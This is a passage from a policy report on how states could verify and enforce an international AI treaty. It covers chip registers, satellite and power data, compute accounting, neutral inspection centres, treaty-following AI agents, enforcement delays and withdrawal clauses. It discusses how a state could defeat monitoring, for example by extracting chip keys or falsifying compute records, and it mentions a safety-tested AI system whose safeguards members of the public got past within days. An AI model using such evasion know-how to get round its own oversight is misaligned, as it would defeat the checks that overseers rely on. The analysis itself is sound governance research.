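| Chip registers and supply-chain tracking | New chips that go missing | Who buys chips, and how many | Could begin now, building on export controls |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Buildings and electricity use | In use, but weak for small sites |
| Inspectors on site | Missing chips, undeclared runs | Potentially code, data and site layout | Could begin now if states grant access |
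| Network monitors and rerun computations | False statements about what chips did | Little, if both sides trust the equipment | Pilots under way |
| Features built into chips | A chip's location or amount of work | General location, usage | Some exist; new ones need years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and research | Whatever the person knows | Could begin now, but unreliable alone |

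### Counting chips

New chips would be relatively easy to track because so few companies make them. A register would follow each chip from the factory through packaging and sale to the data centre that installed it. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, and that in the worst case governments could stop production at any factory they could not track. A factory for frontier AI chips would remain too large and complex to build in secret for some years.

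Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, far more than in the large clusters Epoch AI counted in October 2025. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but found the buildings for only about 15% of the total. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify most of these and leave about a million unaccounted for.

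If those million chips were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could do 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. One secret project is very unlikely to hold them all. But that much computing power could be missing from the first inventory, and the error would last until the missing chips wore out.

Governments have some practice at tracing chips because the United States wants to know whether exported chips stay with their declared buyers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks that an AI treaty could reuse. Comparing a buyer's stated purpose with its line of business is fairly established and reveals little about the buyer. Auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer would be new and more intrusive, but a consortium would need it because a laboratory can rent chips without owning any.

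Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a dozen modest buildings might replace one large data centre. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave.

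Future chips could report their own location. A trusted server would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Several servers could narrow the area further. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, and current chips may not be secure enough to stop a government from doing so.

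### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can observe a state without its permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails. Small sites use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets.

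Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use power at a steady rate day and night, unlike most offices and shops. However, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way. Probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study measures how often power data would produce false alarms.

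Violations would become harder to detect as compute limits fall. About 79,000 H100s could do 10^27 FLOP in a year. If algorithms keep improving at MIRI's estimated rate, then in just under two years a year-long run on fewer than 10,000 H100s could match the result, and satellites could no longer find the site reliably. More efficient chips would bring that date forward, because 10 megawatts would power more computation.

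These estimates assume nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They also warn that their 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis using public data. Intelligence agencies may do much better.

Combining methods helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspectors had to catch 78% of cheats once an undetected win was worth 10. Three independent methods that each caught 40% would just achieve that, since the chance of escaping all three would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. In practice the chances of escaping each method are linked, because a state that hides a building from satellites will also take care to hide its power supply and staff.

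### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors cannot tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one just by finding it. Before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, *Article IV* would require the state to send the treaty's agency all the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and to let the agency's staff examine the data under supervision. The run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, though the agency could extend that period. It could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Under MIRI's later draft, each run could start only after the American and Chinese inspectors approved it.

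Inspectors would then have to establish that the reports were true and complete. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which an operator records everything its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours remain for an illegal run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and can prove what they did for 95% of a 30-day month. The remaining 5% is:

360,000 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10^14 operations ≈ 5×10^23 FLOP

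Two such months would leave enough unexplained computation to break MIRI's ban, so the operator would have to account for well over 95% of its computation. Under Forethought's limit, the same gap would take about 160 years to exceed the limit. A looser limit is much easier to verify because the records can be much less exact.

Inspectors could test the records by rerunning a small random sample of the declared work. If an operator had falsified the records for 300 pieces of work and inspectors reran a random 1% of everything declared, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one. This assumes that rerunning falsely recorded work always gives a visibly different result, which engineers have not yet demonstrated against a capable government.

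### Inspecting without seeing

Rerunning the work means having the code and data, which are exactly what companies and governments want to keep secret. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, guard and inspect together. It would work roughly as follows:

1. As the operator's chips work, trusted equipment produces a short code, or cryptographic commitment, from the program and data. The code reveals nothing about them, but changing the data would produce a different one.
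2. The operator gives these codes to the other side.
3. Later it sends an encrypted copy of the selected work to the neutral data centre.
4. Computers there confirm that the work matches the code and test whether it followed the rules.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

The trusted equipment could be inside the chip or outside it. Some leading AI chips already offer encrypted processing, called "confidential computing", that can also prove which program ran. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current versions could resist a determined state. Outside the chip, the equipment would be a device on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build such a device within several months, but they are less sure how long it would take to install them everywhere, or what it would cost.

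A network device is politically easier to agree on than a new chip feature because it does not need the most advanced manufacturing. The United States and China could make it together in an older factory and examine each other's work. Nobody can fully check the structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have good reason to suspect a monitoring circuit designed by an American company, as would the United States if Huawei designed it.

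The neutral data centre is the weak point in this scheme. It would briefly hold the most valuable secrets of both sides, and each would worry that the other had gained access to it. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would need excellent security and constant monitoring of all the hardware.

Other methods avoid reading the work at all:

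- **Limiting connections.** Chips that train one model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out mostly text. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely but allow only a thin connection to the outside. Each group could still run a model but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising ideas because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to code.
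- **Recognising patterns.** Software can tell training from other work by its use of power, memory and networks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but in tests where operators cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.
- **Counting inside the chip.** The H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults and software can get at them. The same review cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years to get it into enough machines.

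A separate processor attached to existing chips might be quicker, and Scher and Thiergart think one such design could be ready in under two years. For all of these approaches, according to the review, a treaty should aim for equipment that shows when somebody has tampered with it, since no hardware will keep a determined government out forever.

Some verification methods are now being tested in laboratories. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot system for rerunning computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with monitors on the network. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing equipment on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which makes the results more useful than a company's own assurances. But success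 on a rack would not show that a system works at a site with 100,000 chips whose owner wants it to fail.

If every method left doubt about a site, members could require it to switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the reliable fallback for known sites. A shutdown would be expensive for the owner, so operators would have a reason to accept effective monitoring.

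### Checking the joint project

Harack and colleagues rate pooled projects as easy to verify because members would have their own people inside the joint laboratory. The risk is that one member's staff know more than everyone else's. Under "Intelsat for AGI", a New Zealand official could be in an American contractor's building and still not know whether the model on the screen was the one the safety team had tested.

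According to Scher and Thiergart, confidential computing could show that the code and weights in a test were the same as those in training or in use. Similarly, Amodo wants to make it possible to prove that the model doing a company's internal AI research has passed agreed tests. A consortium would need this check most at the start of an intelligence explosion.

Tests of what a model can do are less dependable, because it is much harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. This weakens the exemption in MacAskill's draft for outside models that cannot automate AI research, so the simplest safeguard is to grant very few exemptions.

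### Research that needs only a few chips

Article VIII of the earlier MIRI draft restricts research on better methods for building frontier models, training spread across many sites or consumer hardware, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The treaty's agency would divide this research into controlled work, which members would have to monitor, and banned work. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research.

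Chip monitoring would miss much of the research that goes into powerful AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The MIRI draft would let anyone own up to 16 without supervision, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

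Developers report that many ideas that work on eight chips fail on eight thousand, and some of the most important techniques help only at large scale. A secret group could invent a method in an ordinary office, but it would have to risk detection by running a bigger experiment to find out whether the method mattered.

The number of people to watch is also fairly small. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, although the count ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one includes. He describes 28 possible measures, aimed at secret state projects, established companies and individual researchers. These are some of the stronger ones:

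- **Whistleblowers.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for an informant's family.
- **Interviews.** Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may already interview staff at the sites they visit.
- **Resident auditors.** The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
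- **Automated code review.** An AI system would read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it found forbidden work, leaving the details private.
- **Search warrants.** An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches of offices and computers.

Whistleblowing would probably work better in some member states than in others. An employee in California who reported a secret project could hire a lawyer and might receive a large reward, while one in a military laboratory in an authoritarian state would risk prison or worse. Inspectors might therefore learn more about the most open member than about the one that worried them most. Short-notice inspections also have a discouraging history. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever done so.

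A legal ban might do more than inspections to limit AI research outside the agreement. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He reasons that most people and companies obey laws and that investors avoid illegal businesses. If algorithms improved in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would mean members had to halve their compute limits about every six years instead of every eight months.

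But this depends on people doing the research. If AI systems take over most of it, a government could secretly run thousands of copies, with no employees for inspectors to deter or interview. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people, though, and inspectors could check what companies ask their models to do. Scher suggests preventing the spread of models that are capable of AI research. Once someone can run such a model on consumer hardware, very little of this system would work.

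Reading researchers' messages and reviewing their papers before publication would also be a serious intrusion on scientific work, and Scher accepts that some of the measures may prove undesirable. A consortium that restricted only large training runs would avoid this problem, but it would have to keep lowering its limits.

### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, from the research institute LawAI, proposes that states build AI agents that follow instructions except when doing so would breach a particular treaty. Such an agent would refuse to organise a training run above the limit. If governments used these agents for much of their work, their promises could be harder to break secretly, even without foreign inspectors reading everything the agents did.

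The proposal is circular. Other members would have to verify that all of a government's agents were built this way, since a state planning to cheat would use an agent without the restriction. To do that, they would need to know which models were running on its chips, which requires most of the monitoring described above.

Training AI systems to refuse work that breaks the treaty would make cheating harder in some cases. If AI systems wrote nearly all of a laboratory's code, employees could not use their usual system for a secret project. Someone would have to train or steal a capable model that would do the work.

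The agents would also have to interpret the treaty, and lawyers often disagree about what treaties mean. *Treaty-Following AI* considers letting the agents apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation or giving the treaty its own rules and court, but it treats the technical, legal and political obstacles as unsolved. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of research could make current models refuse to violate international agreements, but that doing the same for much more capable models might be as hard as solving the alignment problem. MIRI's treaty could therefore hardly rely on this method for the systems MIRI fears most.

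### Is a slowdown technically ready?

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. A week later, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argued that governments did not need to wait for those tools. Under what it calls "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, with access to the buildings, code, messages and records of every experiment.

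The practical case for inspectors is quite strong, because AI companies already record much of what their employees and machines do. Inspectors would mainly need an account on those existing systems. By reading the code and questioning the engineers, they could check subtle rules that no satellite or chip counter could, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work alone. Scher and Thiergart more cautiously conclude that most of the technical methods they examined need years of development, but that physical access can often take their place.

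Harack and colleagues seem to contradict this when they say that states cannot yet verify data-centre rules, but much of the difference comes from their assumptions. They look for methods that would work even if armies and intelligence agencies used the same machines and insisted on secrecy. AI Frontiers drops the secrecy requirement, at least for the companies' research. Verification therefore depends largely on how much the two governments would be willing to show each other.

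China is the harder case if Chatham House is right that it cannot let inspectors see weights and training processes. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese companies' own government's regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. But the rules don't provide for independent evaluators to work inside laboratories on an ongoing basis, and admitting foreign inspectors would be a much bigger step.

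AI Frontiers replies that inspectors would reveal little that a determined rival could not already obtain, because employees change jobs, companies publish results, and governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. This argument is partly persuasive for algorithms, which are ideas that people carry with them. It is less persuasive for model weights, which a company can guard, but inspectors could do their work without being allowed to copy the weights.

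The argument is also unlikely to persuade Washington, because the United States has more to lose. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract knowledge from American models. China called the accusation groundless. A government that makes such a charge will not easily give Chinese inspectors access to OpenAI's code. If the agreement later collapsed, the inspectors would go home with a good understanding of how the leading laboratories work, and the race could restart with a smaller gap between the two sides.

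Whole-lab inspection would also miss any laboratory that members don't know about. AI Frontiers expects chip companies' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to expose any large hidden project. That is too confident for a strict treaty like MIRI's, because perhaps a million chips are still unaccounted for. It is more reasonable for a slowdown of a year or two at the largest companies, since a hidden project would have to match their staff as well as their machines. The commentary expects the two countries to use the delay to develop better methods.

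Officials are less hopeful. On the day of the accusations, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a pause, "You can’t, because the Chinese won’t pause," according to the Center for American Progress. Inspections could in principle address that objection by showing whether China had paused. Beijing has objected to measures that would limit its ability to catch up.

American and Chinese experts have focused on easier subjects. In September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations through a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes red lines to keep AI away from nuclear command systems, human control over the most serious cyberattacks and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed the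 plan. Such measures could prevent an accidental war, but neither side would learn from them what the other was training.

On 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers went further in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each could check, and how their researchers could together develop methods for checking them. The researchers divide the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and expect a combination to work best. Joint development would address the suspicion that one side had built a secret weakness into the equipment, but they say that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more testing and the involvement of governments and companies.

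## What happens when a member cheats or leaves?

Inspectors can report violations but rely on other governments to stop them. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the most detailed procedure for this. A government that suspects another member of a violation notifies that member, the Director-General, and the Executive Council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for such replies, and MIRI's researchers think even five may be too long for AI.

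If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council calls for one, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site. Until then, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both sides must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions, which can include military force.

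Every challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, and the article makes no exception for a Council member under suspicion. The United States and China are the only initial members, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The version of the draft in If Anyone Builds It avoids this with a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so the other members could order an inspection in the United States or China over that country's objection. Both countries would find that much harder to accept. The two-member version compensates by giving both countries all the treaty agency's data for their own investigations. A refusal to allow an inspection would also be a warning sign in itself.

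### When members may use force

Under Article XII, any member may take protective actions if there is "credible evidence" that a state or private group, in a member state or a country that never joined, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits. Members may sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. They should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but they may skip these steps in an emergency.

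The acting state does not need the Council's prior approval, but it must publish its purpose, targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not seek regime change, annex territory or seize natural resources. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

The article does not define "credible evidence". The version from If Anyone Builds It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. That presumption would cover a company that ran 1,000 H100s for five weeks. Protective actions must be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing a start-up, but the government that wants to act is the first to judge whether its action meets that standard.

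MIRI's researchers cite several precedents: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case the target was a much weaker state without nuclear weapons. These cases are little help in predicting what would happen if the suspicious data centre were in China or the United States, or in a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty, which would not have promised not to retaliate. Whether the UN Charter permits such strikes is a separate legal dispute.

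### Why enforcement must be quick

Treaty law has a remedy for cheating, but it is slow. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (official text from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 1980) lets a party suspend its own obligations if another's serious breach "radically changes" every party's position. A secret superintelligence project would surely qualify. But Article 65 normally requires the injured party to give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency, and if anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. Even then, suspension would only free the honest members to race and would not stop the cheat.

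Sanctions can take years. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but the Security Council did not impose sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010).

The table shows how much computation a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could do during these delays. That is about the largest cluster researchers have been unable to rule out. A cluster of 10,000 could do a tenth as much.

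| Delay | Length | Computation in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a site after the Council calls for an inspection | 24 hours | 3.5×10^24 FLOP |
| Accused state's deadline to explain itself | 5 days | 1.7×10^25 FLOP |
| Normal notice before suspending a treaty over a breach | 3 months | 3×10^26 FLOP |
| From North Korea's exit to UN sanctions | 3 years 9 months | 4.7×10^27 FLOP |

This cluster would pass MIRI's limit well before inspectors could enter the site. By the deadline for an explanation, it could have done nearly as much computation as it took to train GPT-4. The cluster would need most of a year to reach Forethought's limit, which leaves time for several meetings and a vote. But if members kept lowering that limit for four years to offset better algorithms, the same cluster could then reach it in less than four days.

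Sanctions cannot undo a finished training run. A state under nuclear sanctions needs more uranium or plutonium for each additional bomb, but a state that has trained a model can copy its weights with almost no resources. It would still need chips to run the model on a large scale, so destroying its data centres might limit the damage.

Members have the best chance of stopping a secret project before training starts, because the cheat first has to collect chips and build a site. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). This delay is the strongest argument for MIRI's rule against unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s, since members could act while workers were still installing the machines. But a state with large declared clusters could expel the inspectors and start training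 the same day. MIRI's researchers accept this risk. They estimate that scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might give members a decade or more of warning, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

### Trade bans and shut-off switches

"Intelsat for AGI", the plan published by Forethought, has milder penalties. If a non-member breaks the core rule, a two-thirds vote can end its good standing, and it then loses its benefits and all AI-related trade.

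The draft treaty is vaguer about members that cheat. The vote on good standing covers only non-members, although one line refers to "members that are not in good standing", probably by mistake. A member's violation would come under "enforcement", which also needs two-thirds of the votes, but the draft lists no penalties and sets no deadline for a reply or procedure for inspections. The consortium could presumably withhold profits or refuse to sell the member any more frontier chips, but neither would affect a training run on chips the member already had.

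The shut-off switches could work within minutes, but only in the project's own data centres. They would help if the United States tried to seize the project, but not against a secret cluster elsewhere. Licences built into every frontier chip would cover both cases.

MIRI's researchers also suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either country could permanently disable the other's chips. Alternatively, members could move important data centres to other countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty. The draft requires neither. The switches would work very quickly, but they could make an unrelated crisis worse. During a confrontation over Taiwan, for example, each government might be tempted to shut down the other's AI before the other shut down its own.

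### How a state may leave

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw from a treaty if the treaty's own terms permit it, or at any time if all the parties consent. Many arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party makes that decision itself. Finke surveyed the exit terms of comparable treaties, including these:

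| Treaty | Notice required | Who has used the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years, after a minimum term of about 14 years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
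| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months, but not during an armed conflict | Nobody |

Finke gives the NPT's withdrawal notice period as six months, but Article X requires three. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending once its purpose is achieved.

Some treaties have no exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party can leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN secretariat replied that withdrawal would require every party's consent.

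Forethought's draft treaty has no exit clause either, so a founder that wanted to leave would have to rely on Article 56. Its partners could argue that members had agreed to stay until the permanent arrangement replaced the interim one, by 2045 at the latest. The founder could reply that governments rarely join a commercial venture they cannot leave. Both arguments are reasonable, so the founders should settle the question before they sign.

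### North Korea's exit

North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows how much can go wrong even when a treaty has a clear exit clause. North Korea joined in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, but suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. At the end of 2002 it expelled the international inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

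Lawyers disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was valid. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke a notice before it takes effect, but the article does not provide for pausing one. If North Korea's suspension amounted to a revocation, it had to give notice again and could not leave before April 2003. It is also unclear whether failure to give proper notice invalidates a withdrawal. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that Article X of the NPT words the notice as a promise, not as a condition of leaving. North Korea might therefore have left at once and owed compensation to any state that could show harm from the short notice.

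North Korea blamed its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on American hostility, including the threat of a pre-emptive nuclear attack. Kirgis thinks the validity of the withdrawal did not depend on whether this was true, because Article X leaves the judgement to the departing state. Customary law may require that state to act in good faith, but the NPT does not appoint anyone to check that it does.

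The notice period for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was supposed to give the Security Council time to deal with a dangerous withdrawal, according to *NPT Withdrawal* from Stanford's CISAC. Even when the Council had that time, it did little. In 1993 most members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but because China objected, they only called on it to admit inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. In April 2003 China and Russia blocked even a statement, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

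The other parties to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty never formally settled North Korea's status. The United States still considers it in violation of the treaty. ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, a legal commentary, instead groups it with India, Israel and Pakistan as states whose nuclear programmes others cannot legally challenge.

The doubt about whether North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was valid mattered less than the loss of inspections. Its inspection agreement lasted only while it was a party to the NPT, so a valid withdrawal would also have ended the inspectors' right to be there. An AI treaty that ended inspections when a member left would have the same weakness. Its drafters could require inspections to continue after a member leaves, and could state that a suspended withdrawal notice has to restart from the beginning.

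### MIRI's rule for states that leave

MIRI's researchers tried to close this gap. Their Article XV has the usual "extraordinary events" clause and a 12-month notice period, but during that year the departing state must let the coalition ensure it cannot build dangerous AI after leaving. The state must send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a site the Council approves, or permanently disable them. Other members may still take protective actions against it after it leaves. The researchers acknowledge that these duties go beyond any they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

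Disposing of its chips would be a modest burden for a country with a few hundred, but the United States would have to dispose of more than a million H100-equivalents under a Council on which China had a veto. A government leaving in order to race would never agree to this. It would keep its chips, break the treaty and leave the other members to decide whether to attack. In practice, the rule would mainly give those members a legal argument and, if the state gave notice at all, up to a year to prepare.

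MIRI's researchers cite Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, as a precedent for keeping former members subject to enforcement. But the Council's power to adopt the resolution came from the UN Charter, which North Korea had not left. The resolution does not support a right for individual states to bomb a former treaty partner on their own judgement.

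The rule could also discourage states from joining, because a member that left would have a treaty duty to give up the chips it already owned, and a state that never joined would not. The draft also allows protective actions against non-members, however, so staying out would not prevent those.

### When should the limits end?

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. MIRI's researchers suggest lifting the restrictions only after, for instance, alignment researchers have built up a record of success over many years. Finke considers how states could agree on when to lift restrictions, assuming that the NATO countries and China have capped training computation but cannot switch off each other's chips. Under those conditions, compliance would depend mostly on reputation.

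Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four standards, in order of importance: whether a condition tracks the real danger (accuracy), whether it leaves states enough freedom, whether everyone can tell when it has been met, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. The table gives Finke's ratings on the first three.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Freedom for states | Easy to verify |
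|---|---|---|---|
| None; all parties must consent | Medium | Low | High |
| A fixed time has passed | Low | Medium | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium |
| A new organisation will propose conditions later | Not rated | High | Not rated |

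The most accurate condition is also hard to write down. Finke gives the example of an AI system designed to resist misuse. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions, but several people did within five days of the test opening to the public. A treaty that lifted its limits after the first test would have lifted them too early. Counting incidents has a different problem, since anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents.

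If lifting a ban required a joint project, states would need to form a consortium to end it. But if one particular state had to take part, it could keep the ban in force by refusing to join.

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to race could therefore refuse every proposal and wait. Finke also warns that companies might spend the final years preparing for the agreement to end.

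A fixed computation limit would also become less effective over the five years. At MIRI's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a training run of 10^24 FLOP at the end would match one about 240 times larger at the start, which is more than ten times the computation used to train GPT-4.

### Does an easy exit help?

Finke would also let members leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty has obtained enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members tied to the limits while the outsider trained its model. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke notes that the period should change if construction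 gets faster or if members can reliably monitor outsiders.

The same clause would apply to a leading member that simply wanted to race. The United States could reach Forethought's limit within a month of leaving. MIRI's 12-month notice period would give rivals more time to respond, but it would also delay members threatened by an outsider. Drafters could set a long notice period for ordinary withdrawals and a short one for when inspectors confirm that an outsider is catching up.

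Finke argues that states prefer agreements they can leave, and that a state with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat. The prisoner's dilemma partly supports this. A state that cheats secretly hopes for the best score, 4, by racing while its rival holds back. A state that leaves openly warns its rival, so both race and score 2, less than the 3 they get from mutual restraint. Neither gains by leaving, so the exit clause does little harm as long as the others can restart quickly.

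A state that expects to win an open race gains by leaving, and it can threaten to leave whenever it wants a concession. Easy exit would therefore help attract the United States but make its promise less reliable.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty allowed members to leave after a minimum term, and Japan did. The example supports barring withdrawal for several years and then requiring a long notice period. Japan's notice also ended the treaty for everyone. Without a rule like that, an AI treaty could still bind China and the other remaining members after the United States had left, because Article 55 of the Vienna Convention normally keeps a treaty in force even if it has lost many members. To avoid that, China would have to give its own notice as soon as it learned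 of the American one.

### What a leaving member could keep

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to carry it out but keeps the rights and obligations it has already acquired, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The departing state would not automatically have to return anything. In a joint AI project, the difficult items are chips, model weights and know-how.

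Chips are the easiest to control because they are physical objects. If the United States left Forethought's proposed project, its partners could switch off the half of the chips on American soil or, if the chips had licences, refuse to renew them. The draft does not specify who would own the machines afterwards, or whether a departing member would keep its share of the profits. Requiring that member to sell its shares back at a set price would remove one source of conflict.

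The consortium would own the models, so a departing member would have no right to take the weights. But it might have copied them while the model was running, when the split key doesn't protect them. Nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of a file, so the remaining members would have to assume that a country that had hosted the model might still have the weights.

Know-how would be the hardest to recover. Engineers who had worked on the project for years would remember which methods had worked and which had failed. The treaty could include secrecy duties that continued after withdrawal, but these would be very hard to enforce against a government that wanted to race. The project could instead limit what each country's staff saw, but members would then find it harder to check on one another. A country that was behind could join, learn the best methods and leave, so the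 states with the most to teach would have reason to demand a long minimum membership.

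## Can an AI treaty override older treaties?

A state that joined an AI consortium would still be bound by its older treaties, some of which forbid what the consortium would ask of it. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to ban exports to one another, but a consortium might require them to deny chips to outsiders. MIRI's draft allows members to bomb a data centre as a last resort, even though United Nations members have promised not to attack one another.

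"Override" can mean three different things:

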